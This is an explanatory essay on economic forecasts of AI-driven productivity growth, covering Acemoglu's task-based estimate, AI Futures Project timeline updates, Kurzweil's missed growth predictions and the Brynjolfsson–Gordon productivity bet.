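Better performance on the same tasks can raise Acemoglu's estimate to at most 2.5 percent, which is what his formula gives if AI does those tasks for free. Larger gains require AI that can do more kinds of work and firms that find it worth using. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, AI affects tasks worth half of GDP and does 60 percent of the work in them. The MIT Stone Center converts the scenario's TFP gain to 2.1 percentage points a year through 2030, thirty times Acemoglu's figure.

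Robots would raise the estimate from Acemoglu's formula mainly by increasing the range of tasks that can be automated. Suppose they could do physical tasks worth 30 percent of GDP, half of those tasks were worth automating and the average saving was 40 percent. With a labour share of 57 percent, TFP would rise by 3.4 percent. Even if machines did every task in the economy for free, the formula would give a gain of only 53.5 percent. It estimates the savings from a given round of automation, so it cannot show what would happen if robots built more robots or AI kept inventing better ones.

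### Forecasts of what AI will be able to do

The AI Futures Project, a research group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, updates its forecasts of AI ability several times a year. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading lab would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The August forecasts in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) were only slightly earlier.

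The large change in forecasts came in November, after the independent evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be better than top experts at nearly all tasks before 2028.

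Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, also changed his mind. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He was impressed by how quickly AI had gone from failing at school competition problems to solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. He argues that AI research resembles the parts of mathematics where AI does best, since researchers can test many ideas and measure which ones work.

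Ege Erdil, the Google DeepMind researcher who co-wrote *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, expects slower progress. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gives 2040 as his median date for full automation. He sees a 10 to 20 percent chance that, within three years, AI will improve itself through better software alone, producing many years' worth of progress in a few months. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50 percent.

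None of these is a forecast of economic growth, and most concern work done on a computer. Lifland and colleagues describe their more advanced milestone as AI that can automate all white-collar work. Erdil, however, predicts that by next year AI will be able to control robots well enough to do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. That is close to the survey's moderate scenario for 2030, so he is less sceptical about robots than his date for full automation might suggest.

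The disagreement over dates may matter less for productivity than whether physical work is also automated. To rise fourfold in thirty years, productivity would have to grow by about 7 percent a year if the acceleration began in 2040, and by 4.9 percent if it began in 2028. A fully automated economy could exceed either rate if its robots were cheap and durable enough. An economy that had automated only office work would find it much harder to sustain 4.9 percent for 28 years.

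### How earlier forecasts turned out

In a 2001 essay, the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that economic growth would accelerate, but it did not. *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), an article from the Foundation for American Innovation, interprets the essay as predicting that US GDP would grow by at least 3.5 percent a year from about 2002. Between then and 2024, growth exceeded 3.5 percent only in 2004, during the housing boom, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic.

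In a 2024 book, Kurzweil acknowledged that productivity growth had slowed and argued that GDP misses most of the value of free digital products. He estimated that Americans got more than $1 trillion of value from social media in 2019, compared with $36 billion in advertising revenue. But $1 trillion was only about 5 percent of GDP that year. Counting all of it would have raised annual growth over the previous fifteen years by about 0.3 percentage points, far too little to make the prediction correct.

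Kurzweil's forecasts about technology were much more accurate than his forecasts about growth. Computers kept improving enormously, and he still expects human-level AI at roughly the date he first gave. His record is a reason not to infer faster growth from faster progress in AI.

More recent predictions can soon be tested in a similar way. FAI quotes Musk as forecasting double-digit growth within 12 to 18 months and triple-digit growth within about five years. The first deadline is around mid-2027. FAI fitted a simple statistical model to US growth since late 2020 and found that even one quarter of growth at an annual rate of 10 percent would be far outside the normal range. A quarter at 5 percent would not be, so it would be weak evidence that growth had permanently increased.

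The economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Robert Gordon have a bet about more modest growth. According to *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, an essay by one of Brynjolfsson's business partners, Brynjolfsson wins if productivity in US private nonfarm business grows by an average of more than 1.8 percent a year from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029.

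Brynjolfsson is ahead in his bet with Gordon. The closest official figure, which starts one quarter before the bet, is average productivity growth of 2.3 percent a year up to the third quarter of 2026. If growth since the bet began has been similar, productivity would have to grow by less than about 0.8 percent a year for the rest of the decade for Gordon to win. That could still happen if there is a deep recession or the data are heavily revised.

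The bet's threshold of 1.8 percent may have been easier to reach than it seemed at the time. Gordon noted that productivity had grown by only 1.1 percent a year in the 2010s, which made 1.8 percent look like a large acceleration. But Chad Syverson, writing for EIG (2026), puts growth in that decade at about 1.5 percent a year.

The bet also does not depend on what causes the growth. Brynjolfsson's colleague Daniel Rock thinks the AI now affecting productivity is mostly the machine learning of the 2010s, and that generative AI is too recent to show up in national figures. Brynjolfsson estimates that US productivity grew by 2.7 percent in 2025, and thinks firms are starting to benefit from their earlier investment in AI. But he cautioned in Fortune (2026) that it will take several more periods of sustained growth to confirm a trend. Marketplace (2025) reported the same 2.7 percent rate for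 2024. At that rate, productivity would rise 2.2-fold in thirty years, so Brynjolfsson could win the bet comfortably even if the United States were not on course for a fourfold rise.

These records are better evidence against predictions of an immediate acceleration than against predictions of one at an uncertain date. If one forecaster thinks growth has a 2 percent chance of breaking from its trend each year, and another thinks it never will, the first would put the chance of no break in 24 years at 62 percent. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely to be right should, after 24 years without a break, still give the first a 38 percent chance of being right. Kurzweil expected faster growth almost at once, so the same 24 years count heavily against his prediction.

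The superforecasters in the survey earned their reputation mostly on geopolitical questions, which is little evidence of how well anyone can predict growth twenty years ahead in an economy with machines that have never existed. The AI Futures Project underestimated AI progress, unlike Kurzweil, who overestimated growth. Less than three months before the group's November update, even its most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4 percent chance to AI speeding up research as much as METR's estimate implied.
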